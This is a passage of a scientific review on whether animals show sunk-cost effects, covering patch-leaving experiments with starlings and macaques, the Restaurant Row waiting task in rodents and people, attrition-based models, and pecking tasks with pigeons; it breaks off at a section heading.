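An experiment in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* suggests that a journey still ahead can make an animal stay longer. On the first visit of a session, pigeons stayed longer on a ground-level platform when the other platform was higher than on either platform when both were at the same height. They had not yet flown to the higher platform in that session, so they can't have been trying to justify the flight.

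### One unusually long trip

When every trip takes the same time, nobody can tell whether an animal is responding to the last trip or the next one. An experimenter can separate the two effects by varying how long trips take while keeping the average the same. Calcagno and colleagues give a general version of the theorem in which the right side of the condition is the average gain per patch divided by the average time for a trip plus a stay. If the patches are alike, this number is the same after every trip, and so is the best length of stay.

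Suppose four trips in five take 1 second and the other takes 16, for an average of 4. The forager should stay 4 seconds in every patch, even after the long trip. Over five patches it collects 10 units of food in 40 seconds. A forager that matched each stay to the trip before it would stay 16 seconds after the long trip and 1 second after each of the others, and would collect only 8 units in the same 40 seconds.

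The same test would work for artificial agents trained on patch foraging. It works only if the long trip has no bearing on the future, but in nature one long trip may be a sign of more to come. *Starlings exploiting patches* (Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues, 1990) shows that even this doesn't always justify a longer stay. If the length of the next trip can change only when the animal moves on, staying only postpones a trip it must make anyway. But if conditions change with time, as when a strong wind drops, a forager that waits may find the next trip shorter. It should then stay longer after a long trip, if trips close together in time tend to be similar in length.

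### What starlings do after a long flight

In a field experiment that Kacelnik published in 1984, parent starlings collected mealworms for their nestlings from a dispenser. Kacelnik varied the dispenser's distance from the nest and made each successive mealworm in a visit take longer to arrive. Cuthill and colleagues report that the birds took more mealworms per visit when the average trip was longer, and that the marginal value theorem accurately predicted the average number they took. But travel time stayed constant within each session, so a bird that considered only its last trip would have behaved the same as one that knew the average.

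The 1990 experiment removed this ambiguity. Six captive starlings had to fly back and forth between two perches before they could feed, and a computer chose at random whether each trip would take 5 flights or 60. In the patch, a bird earned portions of food by hopping on another perch. The first portion took one hop, the second two more, the third four more, and the fifth 14 more. The bird could leave at any time, which reset the patch but meant another trip.

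The best policy was to take the same number of portions after every trip, but the birds took about 0.8 more portions after a trip of 60 flights than after one of 5. The number they took depended on the length of the most recent trip, with no detectable effect from the two trips before it.

Two results count against the idea that the birds had more room in their crops (the pouch where a bird stores food) after a long trip. First, if room were the limit, a large meal should have left less of it for the next one, but large meals tended to follow large meals. Second, Cuthill and colleagues gave six other starlings a patch where every portion took five hops and the food ran out after five portions. These birds took all five on more than 85 percent of visits, regardless of trip length. Taking everything is the best policy when the food doesn't get harder to obtain, and a bird with limited room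 after short trips could not have done it.

### A bias or an estimate

The first group behaved as we would expect from birds with a sunk-cost bias. A bird that wanted to justify the effort of reaching a patch would consider only the trip that led there, since earlier trips led to other patches. Cuthill and colleagues weigh four explanations, none of which is a sunk-cost bias. The one that best fits both experiments is that starlings estimate how long travel usually takes, relying heavily on their last trip.

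The theorem assumes that the forager doesn't need to make such an estimate. Stephens points out in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* that the standard patch model assumes a completely informed forager that learns nothing while it forages. A real starling has to learn from experience how far apart patches are. In the worked example, after a 16-second trip, a bird that gave equal weight to that trip and to a long-run average of 4 seconds would act as if travel took 10 seconds. It would therefore stay 10 seconds, which is too long, but not as long as if it had relied on the last trip alone. The real starlings also responded less to the last trip than they should have if they had treated it as typical.

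If the birds kept a running average in which the last trip counted for half and older trips faded gradually, the trip before last should have had about half the effect of the last one, or 0.4 portions. The measured differences ranged from −0.18 to 0.09. The estimate explanation therefore works only if the birds combined their last trip with a stable, long-run average. Cuthill and colleagues suggest something like this, and their calculations indicate that relying partly on recent trips works well across many environments if a bird doesn't know how quickly travel times change. Selection might therefore favor the rule, but the calculations don't show that starlings use it.

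Tiredness could also explain the result. A bird that has just made 60 flights has a forward-looking reason to put off the next one. Hunger is a less likely explanation, because the time since a bird's last visit to a patch had no effect on how much it took.

Birds in the second group sometimes kept hopping after the fifth portion, when no more food would come, and they did this more after short trips than after long ones. A simple sunk-cost bias predicts the opposite, because the birds should be more reluctant to leave a patch that was hard to reach. The estimate explanation doesn't predict this either, because a bird that expects long trips loses less by checking for more food. Cuthill and colleagues suggest that the birds miscounted, and did so more often when mistakes had smaller consequences.

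Another proposed test uses lights to show the birds how long future trips will be. If a starling knew how long future trips would be and still stayed longer after a long one, a mistaken estimate of travel time could not explain it. An experimenter could check whether tiredness was responsible by replacing the flights with waiting.

Fitting a model to the animals' behavior is not enough to settle the question. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* includes a version of the theorem in which animals act on their own estimates of travel time and of how quickly patches run down. The modelers choose the estimates that best match the observed stays, so a sunk-cost bias that made a forager stay 10 seconds instead of 4 would look like a belief that travel takes 10 seconds. An independent measure of what the animal expects, like the pecking that showed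 when Kacelnik's starlings expected food, would help distinguish the bias from the belief.

Animals can also stay too long for reasons unrelated to the last trip. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, the best stay was 89 seconds in short-travel sessions and 147 seconds in long-travel sessions, and the rats stayed longer than that on average in both. Their first visits were close to the best length or shorter, but later visits grew longer, in some conditions to nearly twice the best length. Travel time stayed the same throughout a session, so it can't explain the increase.

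### Monkeys that wash their food too long

Rosien, Fannin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Food-washing monkeys recognize the law of diminishing returns* that the effort of walking to the sea led some wild monkeys to commit the sunk-cost fallacy. They studied long-tailed macaques on Koram Island in Thailand, where tourists throw fruit onto the beach. The sand that sticks to the fruit is mostly quartz, which is harder than tooth enamel. A monkey can brush the sand off with its hands or carry the food to the water and wash it.

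The researchers put cucumber slices in trays 15 meters from the sea. Some slices had almost no sand on them, some had a moderate amount, and the ones the researchers had buried had the most. They recorded 42 monkeys handling food 1,282 times. Carrying food to the water took 22 seconds on average. When a researcher imitated the monkeys' movements, washing removed about 93 percent of the sand and brushing about 76 percent.

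Their model treats sand removal as the gain and the walk as the travel time. A reviewer of *Food-washing monkeys recognize the law of diminishing returns* repeated the calculation and found it mathematically identical to the marginal value theorem. Let *h* be the time before cleaning starts, which is 1 second to look and reach plus any walk, and let *c* be the cleaning time needed to remove half the sand. After *t* seconds of cleaning, the monkey has removed a share *t*/(*c* + *t*), so its average rate of removal is

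*t* / [(*c* + *t*)(*h* + *t*)].

This is highest when its reciprocal, *ch*/*t* + *c* + *h* + *t*, is lowest, which happens at *t* = √(*ch*). Rosien and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.27 seconds for washing and 0.99 seconds for brushing. The last two columns below follow from their estimates.

| | Walk | Predicted best time | Observed time | Sand left at best and observed times | Fall in removal rate |
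|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | 22 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 1.5 times the best | 10% and 7% | 1% |
| Brushing | None | 0.98 seconds | 3.0 times the best | 50% and 25% | 24% |

Mainly middle-ranking monkeys washed their food, so they were the ones that over-washed it. The highest- and lowest-ranking monkeys brushed their food instead, also for too long. Rosien and colleagues suggest that dominant monkeys skip washing to eat faster, even though this damages their teeth. The evidence about rank comes from a single group, and a reviewer called their broader explanation, based on reproduction and aging, premature.

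These results don't justify a sunk-cost interpretation. If the walk made monkeys clean for too long, they should have over-cleaned more when washing, which requires a walk, than when brushing, which doesn't, but they over-cleaned less. This comparison isn't decisive because different monkeys favored the two methods, but monkeys clearly over-clean even when they haven't walked.

In the model, the walk is also a legitimate reason to wash for longer. With no walk, the best washing time would be only about half a second. It rises to 2.4 seconds because a monkey that has to walk 22 seconds to clean its next piece of food should make more of each trip. Washing for about 1.2 seconds past the predicted best time reduces the remaining sand by nearly a third and the overall rate of removal by about 1 percent. This may well be worthwhile for an animal that dislikes sand or benefits from keeping its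 teeth. Rosien and colleagues suggest that over-washing might bring a future benefit by making teeth last longer.

The monkeys seem to care about the amount of sand left on a slice. At the same distance from the sea, the median washing time rose from almost zero for the cleanest slices to 3.3 seconds for the sandiest. The model predicts the same cleaning time for a lightly dusted slice as for a heavily coated one because it includes only the share of sand removed.

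The prediction also depends on estimates of cleaning speed, which Rosien and colleagues based on 18 simulations by one researcher imitating a monkey, three for each method at each level of sand. If monkeys need twice as long as that person to wash off half the sand, the best washing time is about 3.5 seconds, close to the time the researchers observed. In their reply to reviewers, they say they left variation in walking time out of the main prediction because some long walks involved monkeys dropping slices and struggling to pick them up. Including it made the prediction less certain but left the average about the same.

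An experimenter could test for a sunk-cost effect by placing the trays at different distances from the sea in random order, with the same amount of sand on every slice. Monkeys affected by the last walk would wash longer after carrying food farther, even though the average walk had not changed. As with the starlings, the experimenter would still have to rule out that the monkeys expected the next walk to be just as long.

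## Does time already waited make animals less likely to quit?

The best-known evidence that animals persist because of what they have already spent comes from tasks in which the animal can leave at any moment and a signal shows how long it still has to wait, such as a tone that tells a mouse how many seconds remain before a pellet arrives. The signal leaves the mouse less room for error than a starling that takes extra food after a long trip, which may be wrong about how long the next trip will be.

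### Restaurants for rodents and videos for people

In the Restaurant Row task, a hungry rat or mouse runs around a maze past four feeding sites, called "restaurants". Each supplies a different flavor of pellet (chocolate, banana, grape or plain) after a delay. In *Mice learn to avoid regret*, Sweis, Thomas and Redish (2018) gave each of 31 mice an hour a day to earn all its food, so time spent waiting at one restaurant left less time for the others.

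Each restaurant had an offer zone and a wait zone. When a mouse entered the offer zone, the pitch of a tone signaled the delay, which was picked at random from 1 to 30 seconds. The mouse could skip the offer and run on, or accept it by moving into the wait zone. The countdown started only then, and the pitch dropped step by step as the delay ran down. The mouse could still quit during the countdown, but it then lost the offer and had to go on to the next restaurant.

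The mice faced only 1-second delays in the first week, and the longest delays began on day 18. They then accepted most offers regardless of the delay and abandoned many of them in the wait zone. Over the next two weeks they learned to quit sooner, and their food intake recovered. After that, they learned to turn down bad offers before starting to wait.

In Web-Surf, a version for people, participants have 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips of kittens, dancing, landscapes and bicycle accidents. A download bar shows the delay and starts to shrink only when the participant accepts it.

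Rodents and people generally accept delays below some threshold and refuse longer ones. The threshold depends on how much they like the flavor or type of video. Redish and colleagues define the value of an offer as the threshold minus the delay. For a mouse with a threshold of 18 seconds, a 10-second offer is worth 8 and a 20-second offer is worth −2. Most quits happen after an animal has accepted an offer above its threshold, while the time left is still above it, so quitting usually corrects a mistake.

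### The same pattern in three species

In 2018 Brian Sweis, David Redish and colleagues published results in *Science* from 32 mice, 10 rats and 65 undergraduates. They sorted the moments of each wait by time already waited and time remaining, then checked how often the subject went on to get the reward. With the same time left, all three species were more likely to finish if they had already waited longer.

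Mice that spent longer in the offer zone before accepting were no more likely to finish the wait, even though that time came out of the same limited budget. Sweis told Scientific American that people often attribute the sunk-cost effect to a dislike of wasting resources, but that the time subjects wasted on the initial decision made no difference.

This contrast is the best argument that rodents and people share a bias toward sticking with commitments. Ten seconds in the offer zone leave a mouse as hungry as ten seconds in the wait zone, so hunger can't explain why only time in the wait zone makes it less likely to quit. Energy use also can't explain why people wait longer for kitten videos. Redish and colleagues propose that quitting means recognizing a mistake, and that the mistake looks bigger the more time the subject has put into it. On this account, time spent before accepting has no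 effect because the subject hasn't yet made a choice that could be a mistake.

They also have an argument that doesn't rely on comparing long waits with short ones. The delay counts down only in the wait zone, so the efficient approach is to accept at once and decide while waiting. Yet all three species spend time deciding in the offer zone, and mice and rats spend more time there as they gain experience. Redish and colleagues suggest that all three do this because it is hard to quit once they have started waiting. Attrition can't explain this habit, but there may be a more ordinary reason. For example, a mouse may find it easier to run past a restaurant than to go in and come out again.

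### A model with no sunk-cost bias

Ott and colleagues built a simulated agent that ignores the time it has waited and found that it produces the same pattern. The agent has a willingness to wait, *W*, measured in seconds. At the start of each trial, *W* is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 5. The agent accepts an offer of *O* seconds if *W* is greater than *O*. After that, *W* moves up or down each second by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, and the agent quits if, after *t* seconds,

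*W* < *O* − *t*.

The right side is the time remaining. This is the rule for the forward-looking mouse in the first section, which should stay as long as *R* − *cn* exceeds *Q*, meaning that the seconds left, *n*, are fewer than (*R* − *Q*)/*c*. In Ott and colleagues' model, (*R* − *Q*)/*c* is *W*, which varies because the animal's appetite or attention varies.

Suppose three agents are initially willing to wait 16, 20 and 30 seconds, and each is willing to wait 8 seconds less by the time 10 seconds remain.

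| Willingness at the start | Willingness with 10 seconds left | 15-second offer | 25-second offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 8 seconds | Accepts, then quits | Refuses |
| 20 seconds | 12 seconds | Accepts and stays | Refuses |
| 30 seconds | 22 seconds | Accepts and stays | Accepts and stays |

With 10 seconds left, one of the three agents quits the 15-second offer, and none quits the 25-second offer. The only agent that accepts both offers behaves the same way in both, but an observer comparing the quit rates would conclude that waiting 15 seconds had made the agents more committed than waiting 5.

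This kind of selection is strong with Ott and colleagues' numbers. An agent whose starting willingness to wait follows their bell curve accepts about 73 percent of 15-second offers and only 8 percent of 25-second offers. When it accepts, it is willing to wait an average of 20.3 seconds for the 15-second offers and 27.3 seconds for the 25-second offers.

A better estimate of each animal's threshold wouldn't solve this problem. An agent whose willingness to wait never changed would never quit an offer it had accepted for good reason, because the time left only gets shorter. The 2018 analysis only works if animals quit, so it relies on the fluctuations that cause the bias. Ott and colleagues say the same problem affects *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, in which monkeys followed a moving target with a joystick and could stop at any time. The problem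 also applies to *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, which sorts runs of lever presses in the same way.

This account also fits the lack of an effect in the offer zone. An animal may take a long time to decide because the offer is close to its threshold, so a long delay doesn't necessarily mean it is keen on the food. Time in the offer zone therefore doesn't filter out the less willing animals the way time in the wait zone does.

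### Does the effect survive without selection?

Redish and colleagues agree that the model reproduces the pattern but deny that attrition is the reason. They changed the model so that the agent accepts every offer, which should prevent selection at the entrance. The apparent sunk-cost effect remained and, if anything, got bigger.

But accepting every offer doesn't prevent selection, because the agents can still quit. In the table, the agents willing to wait 16 and 20 seconds would now enter the wait zone for the 25-second offer and leave almost at once, because the time left would be more than they were willing to wait. After 15 seconds, only the agent willing to wait longest would remain, just as before.

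The change can also make the effect look bigger because Redish and colleagues compare agents that have already waited with agents that have just entered and have the same time left. When agents accept everything, the ones that have just entered include many that would otherwise have refused. These agents quit more often, which widens the gap between the two groups.

Redish and colleagues also ran the model with many combinations of the two kinds of randomness and found that the strength of the attrition bias did not predict the size of the sunk-cost effect. But they measured attrition only by the agents' willingness at the start of the trial, and Ott and colleagues had pointed out that chance changes during the wait also determine which agents are left.

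Suppose every agent starts out willing to wait 26 seconds and accepts both offers. Three seconds later, half are willing to wait another 32 seconds and the other half another 20. On the 25-second offer, 22 seconds remain, so the agents willing to wait only 20 quit. On the 15-second offer, 12 seconds remain, so everyone stays. If all the remaining agents then lose 12 seconds of willingness by the time 10 seconds are left, half of those on the 15-second offer quit and none of those on the 25-second offer do.

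All the agents in this example started with the same willingness, so Redish and colleagues' measure would show no attrition. Yet agents whose willingness had fallen still dropped out during the long wait. Redish and colleagues found that the sunk-cost effect in the model depends mainly on the size of the random changes during the wait, as we would expect if this kind of selection is responsible.

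### What counts as sensitivity to sunk costs

The agent quits when *W* falls below a threshold. This threshold drops by one second for every second that passes, so quitting gets harder as the wait goes on. *W* can also drift upward without limit, away from the threshold. Redish and colleagues say that both features make the agent sensitive to time spent. When they kept the threshold fixed at the length of the original offer and stopped *W* from rising, the effect disappeared.

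But the threshold drops because there is less time left to wait. An agent with a fixed threshold treats a 25-second delay as 25 seconds even when the food is 10 seconds away. Suppose that with 10 seconds left it is willing to wait 20 more. It will stay if it has waited 5 seconds, because its threshold is the full delay of 15 seconds, but leave if it has waited 15, because its threshold is 25. Time already waited makes this agent more likely to quit, which is the opposite of the usual sunk-cost bias, so fixing the threshold doesn't produce a neutral model to compare with the original.

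Stopping *W* from rising removes the agents that survive a long wait because they happened to become keener. The attrition explanation relies partly on these survivors, so it also predicts a smaller effect without them. The disappearance of the effect therefore doesn't show which side is right.

The two sides also mean different things by sensitivity to sunk costs. Under what Redish and colleagues call the literal definition, an agent is sensitive if it becomes less likely to quit the longer it has waited. Ott and colleagues ask whether the time waited *causes* the agent to stay. If two of their simulated agents have 10 seconds left and are willing to wait 12, they have the same chance of finishing, even if one has waited 5 seconds and the other 15. By the definition used since the first section, neither shows a sunk-cost effect. The economist in the coffee line would show one under the literal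 definition, although she pays no attention to how long she has waited.

Real animals may not be like the simulated agent. Waiting might itself make a mouse more willing to stay, which would be a genuine sunk-cost effect. Redish and colleagues suggest that the animal could learn to associate the countdown with food, so that the countdown increases its motivation to stay. In Ott and colleagues' model, by contrast, willingness is as likely to fall as to rise from one second to the next, and it is higher after a long wait only among the agents that are still waiting.

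### How well the model fits real animals

Redish and colleagues found that the time already waited mattered mainly in bad deals, while the time left was still above the subject's threshold. This held for two groups of mice, one group of rats and two groups of people tested online, but the difference was not significant in the 65 undergraduates. The researchers take this pattern as a sign that the effect comes from conflict over whether to correct a mistake.

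But their own simulations of Ott and colleagues' model show the same concentration in bad deals, so that concentration can't distinguish the explanations. One likely reason for it is that nearly every agent finishes once the remaining wait is short, so the time already waited can make little difference.

The model does much worse when Redish and colleagues fit it to individual animals. They estimated the variation in each animal's starting willingness from how sharply it switched from accepting to refusing as delays got longer. They then looked for an amount of random change during the wait that would reproduce two effects: how much the animal's chance of finishing depended on the delay when it had just started waiting, and how much the time already waited raised that chance. With 208 mice and 46 rats, the model got at least one of these effects wrong in every group. In mice, it could match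 the effect of time already waited only by getting the effect of the delay badly wrong.

So the simulated agent is not a good description of a rodent. Ott and colleagues had not claimed that it was, and their objection doesn't require it to be, because attrition will occur in any animal whose willingness to wait varies from trial to trial and lasts for at least a few seconds. But because the model fits poorly, nobody can use it to calculate how much of the effect is due to attrition. Attrition could account for all of the effect or only part of it, and neither paper provides an estimate.

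### Attention and predictable delays

Redish and colleagues also point to conditions in which the effect weakens or disappears, since a statistical artifact might be expected to appear in all conditions. The clearest case comes from *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, which reports an online experiment with Web-Surf. In one version, 259 people only watched the download bar. In the other, 280 people also had to click a yellow button within two seconds whenever it darkened, which happened every 7 to 10 seconds.

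In the version without the button, the longer people had waited, the less their chance of finishing depended on the time left. This matches the effect in the 2018 results, although time already waited had no significant effect on its own. In the version with the button, time already waited had no significant effect on its own or on how much the time left mattered. The researchers suggest that people have to notice a cost before it can influence them.

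However, the button also made people quit less often. They abandoned 1.3 percent of the videos they had accepted, compared with 3.1 percent when there was no button. With so few quits, those still waiting are almost the same group as those who started, so attrition has little effect, and a real sunk-cost effect would be hard to detect. We should therefore expect a weaker result when people have a button to watch, whether the cause is attrition or sunk cost.

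Another problem is that this analysis pools everyone's choices within each version, across all four types of video. Patient people accept more of the long delays, as do people who have reached their favorite type of video, so these cases account for a larger share of the waits that have lasted 15 seconds than of those that have lasted 5. The pooled results could therefore show persistence rising with time waited even if each person's willingness to wait for a given type of video hardly changed.

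People rarely quit in other versions of the task either. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports on Movie Row and Candy Row, which offer videos and candy. Participants left before the end on 0.7 percent of the trials in which they had stepped up to wait, and only 62 of 296 people ever quit in their first session. The evidence about people therefore comes from a few decisions by a minority of participants. This makes it very uncertain whether people are just as likely as rodents to commit the sunk-cost fallacy, as Smithsonian Magazine reported after the 2018 study.

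Predictable delays also weaken the effect, at least in rats. Redish and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment without a separate offer zone. In one task, each restaurant's delay stayed the same all day, so a rat knew it after one lap. In the other, the delay was random on every visit. Time already waited had a smaller effect when the delays were known, but the effect began at once. With random delays, it began only after about 5 seconds, which Redish and colleagues interpret as the time the rats needed to commit.

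Attrition could produce both results. The rats made more consistent choices when they knew the delay, which suggests that their willingness to wait varied less and that attrition therefore had less effect. When delays were random, the rats slowed down on entering each restaurant and left only after a few seconds. Before any had left, the rats still waiting were the same ones that had entered, so comparing long and short waits would show no difference.

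Redish and colleagues tested whether time spent deciding also counts as a sunk cost. They compared the rodents' behavior with two versions of the model, one in which the quit threshold starts to drop on entry and another in which it starts to drop only after the decision. The rats' behavior seemed to fit the version that leaves out deciding time, while the behavior of mice that had not yet learned to use the offer zone seemed to fit the version that includes it. The evidence is weak because the result for rats depends on leaving out one animal, and for mice the preferred curve explains 31 percent of the variation, compared with 29 percent for a straight line.

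### Changing the mouse brain

More recent work has tried to change the effect by intervening in the brain. In *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, Durand-de Cuttoli, Issler and colleagues (2025) studied 40 male and female mice. They used a virus to make some of the mice produce LINC00473 in a part of the brain involved in reconsidering choices. Mice don't normally have this human RNA molecule, and earlier research had linked low levels of it to depression in women.

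All the groups were more likely to finish the longer they had waited, but only once delays reached 30 seconds. The effect was absent when the longest delay was 15 seconds. Among the mice with the added RNA, it was stronger in females and weaker in males. The treatment did not change which offers the mice accepted, and time in the offer zone again had no effect on whether they finished.

This shows that some behavior in the wait zone depends on the prefrontal cortex, but that behavior may not be sensitivity to sunk costs. The treated females also quit more often and sooner than the treated males. In Ott and colleagues' model, larger random changes in willingness to wait lead to more quitting and a larger apparent sunk-cost effect. The treatment might therefore have made the females' willingness to wait less stable, without making them care more about the time they had spent. The lack of an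 effect with delays of up to 15 seconds is also compatible with attrition, since fewer of those delays are long enough to filter out less willing mice.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Ott and colleagues propose changing the delay while the animal waits. At a random moment, the tone would jump to a new pitch, signaling a new remaining delay unrelated to the original one. The experimenter would then compare animals that had the same new delay but had waited for different lengths of time before the change. In their simulations, the apparent effect disappeared under this design. It came back when they added a real sunk-cost bias, making the agent willing to wait one second longer for every second it had already waited.

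The design relies on the stated assumption that the animal judges the new delay afresh. If its earlier willingness to wait carries over, the problem returns. Of the three agents in the table, only the one willing to wait 30 seconds is still waiting 15 seconds into a 25-second offer, and it would probably be more willing than the others to wait through the next delay too.

A gate would avoid this. The mouse would choose whether to enter a restaurant without knowing the delay, as in the versions that have no offer zone. A gate would then close behind it for 5 or 15 seconds, picked at random, and open as a tone signaled that 20 seconds remained. Because no mouse could leave before the gate opened or know in advance how long it would be held, the mice held for 15 seconds would be as keen on average when they entered as those held for 5. If they then quit less often, the extra waiting must have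 been responsible. The remaining delay should be long because Redish and colleagues find the effect mainly in bad deals. In simulations by Durand-de Cuttoli and colleagues, a mouse facing delays of 1 to 30 seconds gets the most food by waiting no longer than 10 seconds at any restaurant, so a 20-second delay would be a bad deal.

Ten extra seconds might also make a mouse slightly hungrier. To check, the experimenter could hold mice in the corridor for 10 extra seconds on some trials, before they reached the restaurant. If waiting there had the same effect, commitment to the offer would not explain it.

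The main weakness of the gate is that the mouse doesn't choose to keep waiting while the gate is shut. Redish and colleagues could argue that time counts as a sunk cost only if the animal was free to leave, so a negative result would not completely rule out their account. A positive result would be harder to dispute. Ordinary trials with the same mice would also show how much larger the effect looks when animals can drop out, giving a first estimate of how much attrition contributed to the 2018 results.

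## Does prior work keep animals going when the remaining work is known?

A pigeon pecking for food has to keep working, whereas a mouse waiting for a pellet only has to stay where it is. Researchers have used pecking to design a task in which the animal should often abandon what it has started. Many trials need little work, some need much more, and the animal can restart at any time.

Navarro and Fantino (2007), in *The Role of Discriminative Stimuli in the Sunk Cost Effect*, describe the version of the task they gave to four pigeons in 2005. Each bird could peck a food key or an escape key. Food came after 10 pecks on half the trials, 40 on a quarter, 80 on an eighth, and 160 on the remaining eighth. One peck on the escape key started a new trial, with a new requirement picked at random.

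At the start of a trial, a bird needs 45 pecks on average. If 10 pecks bring no food, it must be on one of the longer trials, and the expected number of pecks still to come is

½ × 30 + ¼ × 70 + ¼ × 150 = 70.

| Pecks made without food | Expected pecks left if the bird continues | Expected pecks left if it restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 46 |
| 40 | 80 | 46 |
| 80 | 80 | 46 |

The last column includes the peck on the escape key and assumes that the bird finishes the next trial. A bird that restarts after every 10 unrewarded pecks does better still. On average, it needs 21 pecks per reward, which covers two trials of 10 pecks and one restart.

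When the food key changed color after 10, 40 and 80 pecks, all four pigeons restarted every time. When the key stayed white, three of them finished 97 to 100 percent of the long trials, and the fourth finished at most 4 percent. Navarro and Fantino concluded that animals persist when they can't tell that conditions have worsened.

### Honoring past work or losing track of it

In this task, a bird has to keep track of its past pecks to know when to stop, because only those pecks show that it is on a long trial. A bird that ignored them would carry on. If a bird always finishes its trials, it has about 50 pecks left on average at a randomly chosen moment, compared with 46 if it restarts, so a bird that had lost count would gain very little by restarting. Researchers nevertheless usually count every long trial the animal finishes as a sunk-cost error.

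Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016) make a related objection in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*. Continuing with Concorde was a mistake because the governments knew it was unprofitable, whereas the pigeons persisted only when nothing showed them they should stop.

Paula Magalhães and Geoffrey White reviewed the animal experiments in 2016. According to *The sunk cost effect across species*, Behaviorist Book Club's summary of their review, animals as well as people persist after prior investment. The experiments do show persistence, but many don't show that past investment caused it.

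Pigeons can keep a rough count of their pecks without a signal. In *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons* (Macaskill and Hackenberg, 2012), birds that restarted usually did so after 10 to 20 pecks, although restarting after 10 was best. These birds had earlier finished the long trials too. They began restarting after training in which it saved much more work, and they continued when the original requirements returned.

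The saving from restarting apparently has to be large relative to the total work before pigeons will abandon a trial. Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012), in *Providing a reinforcement history that reduces the sunk cost effect*, doubled all four requirements and then doubled them again. Continuing after the shortest requirement now took 99 more pecks on average than restarting, but four of six pigeons still finished the long trials. The ratio between the two options had hardly changed, so a bird that compares amounts of work by their ratio would find the better choice no easier to recognize.

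Rats show a similar mixture of sensitivity and persistence. Eight rats pressed a lever for diluted condensed milk, which took 10 presses on two thirds of the trials and a larger number on the rest. To minimize presses per reward, they should have restarted whenever the larger number was 30 or more. They finished almost 90 percent of the longer trials when these took up to 40 presses, and about half when they took 50 or more. However, each session ended after 60 trials and a restart used one up, so a rat that always restarted on the longer trials would have earned 40 rewards instead of 60. Finishing was therefore a mistake only if the extra milk wasn't worth the extra presses. The evidence from rats is also divided, since *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* cites a 2017 experiment in which rats behaved optimally.

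### What a signal changes

If animals persist only because they don't notice the change, a clear signal should stop them. Macaskill and Hackenberg tested this with three pigeons by making the food key flash after 10 pecks. The flashing reduced persistence in 10 of 13 comparisons. One bird stopped making the error, and the other two made it less often.

The flashing also made birds restart in several conditions where finishing would have taken less work. A signal that only helped them judge the remaining work shouldn't have done this. Macaskill and Hackenberg suggest that the birds may have restarted to get away from a light they associated with hard work. If so, the drop in persistence overstates how much uncertainty had contributed to persistence.

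Navarro and Fantino repeated the color experiment with people, who pressed computer keys for imaginary dollars. In the second session, people without color changes finished 57 percent of the long trials, compared with 35 percent for people with them. But 14 of the 39 people without color changes never used the escape key, compared with 2 of the 29 with them. Excluding these people reduces the figures to 33 and 30 percent. The colors may therefore have worked mainly by prompting people to try restarting, rather than by helping them judge the remaining work each time.

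The monkey experiment also varied whether a signal marked the change. Julia Watzek and Sarah Brosnan trained 26 capuchins and 7 rhesus macaques to keep a cursor on a moving target with a joystick, and the 13 capuchins and 6 macaques that passed the training went on to the test. They had to track the target for 1 second on half the trials, 5 seconds on a quarter and 7 seconds on a quarter. If a monkey let the target go, the trial ended without food and a new one began at once.

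The expected time left is 3.5 seconds at the start. After 1 second without a reward, it rises to 5 seconds, because either 4 or 6 seconds remain. After 5 seconds, it falls to 2 seconds. A monkey should therefore quit after 1 second, but should finish if it has already tracked for 5 seconds.

The monkeys completed nearly all the 1-second trials and fewer of the long ones. For capuchins, the odds of finishing were about 11 times lower on 5-second trials than on 1-second trials, and 19 times lower on 7-second trials. For macaques, they were only about 4 and 5.5 times lower. In one condition, the background turned light gray after 1 second and dark gray after 5. This multiplied the odds of quitting long trials by 2 to 3 for capuchins and by 1.3 to 1.5 for macaques, though both species still finished many of the long trials.

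Watzek and Brosnan conclude that animals persist partly because persisting resolves uncertainty. That could be useful while a monkey is still learning how long the trials can be. Once it knows, finding out the length of one trial doesn't help with the next, because the computer picks each length at random. The signal also left some uncertainty, since light gray could mean that either 4 or 6 seconds remained.

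The monkeys' training may also explain the persistence that remained. In its last phase, the required time could be anything from 0 to 8 seconds, with all times equally likely. The expected time left was 4 seconds at the start, 3.5 after 1 second, and less with every further second, so continuing was always better than restarting. The monkeys may have carried a habit of continuing into the test, and they did quit more long trials as testing went on. But their improvement leveled off while they were still finishing at least a quarter of the 5- or 7-second trials.

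The monkeys also had little to gain by quitting. A monkey that always quit after 1 second would track for an average of 2 seconds per pellet, compared with 3.5 if it always finished, and it would have to catch the target again each time. The researchers think macaques may have persisted more because they found tracking easier, and expect both species to quit if the long trials took 15 or 30 seconds.

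### Mice with a light that brightens

None of these results separates the effect of past work from the effect of the work remaining. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* tries to separate them by comparing runs of lever presses with the same number of presses left. Ten thirsty mice chose between two levers. One gave a small drink for a fixed number of presses, either 6 or 12. The other gave two or five times as much water, but the number of presses it required rose by one after each reward. A light grew brighter as the mouse got closer to finishing a run.

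*Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* reports that, with the same number of presses left on the second lever, mice were more likely to finish if they had already made more presses. The effect appeared in three of the four combinations of work and reward. The exception was the combination that made the second lever least attractive, where it gave only twice as much water as an alternative that took just 6 presses. The paper concludes that mice are close to rational in that condition, but the result was fairly near the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08), so it is weak evidence that the effect had disappeared.

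If a mouse switched levers partway through a trial, it heard a burst of white noise and the trial ended. This gave it a reason to keep pressing the lever it had chosen. But the noise was the same no matter how many presses the mouse had made, so it explains a general reluctance to switch better than a reluctance that grows with past work.

Selective dropout could produce the growth, as in the waiting tasks. A brighter light doesn't prevent selective dropout, because a mouse can still give up after any press.

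### Pigeons that finish the longer task

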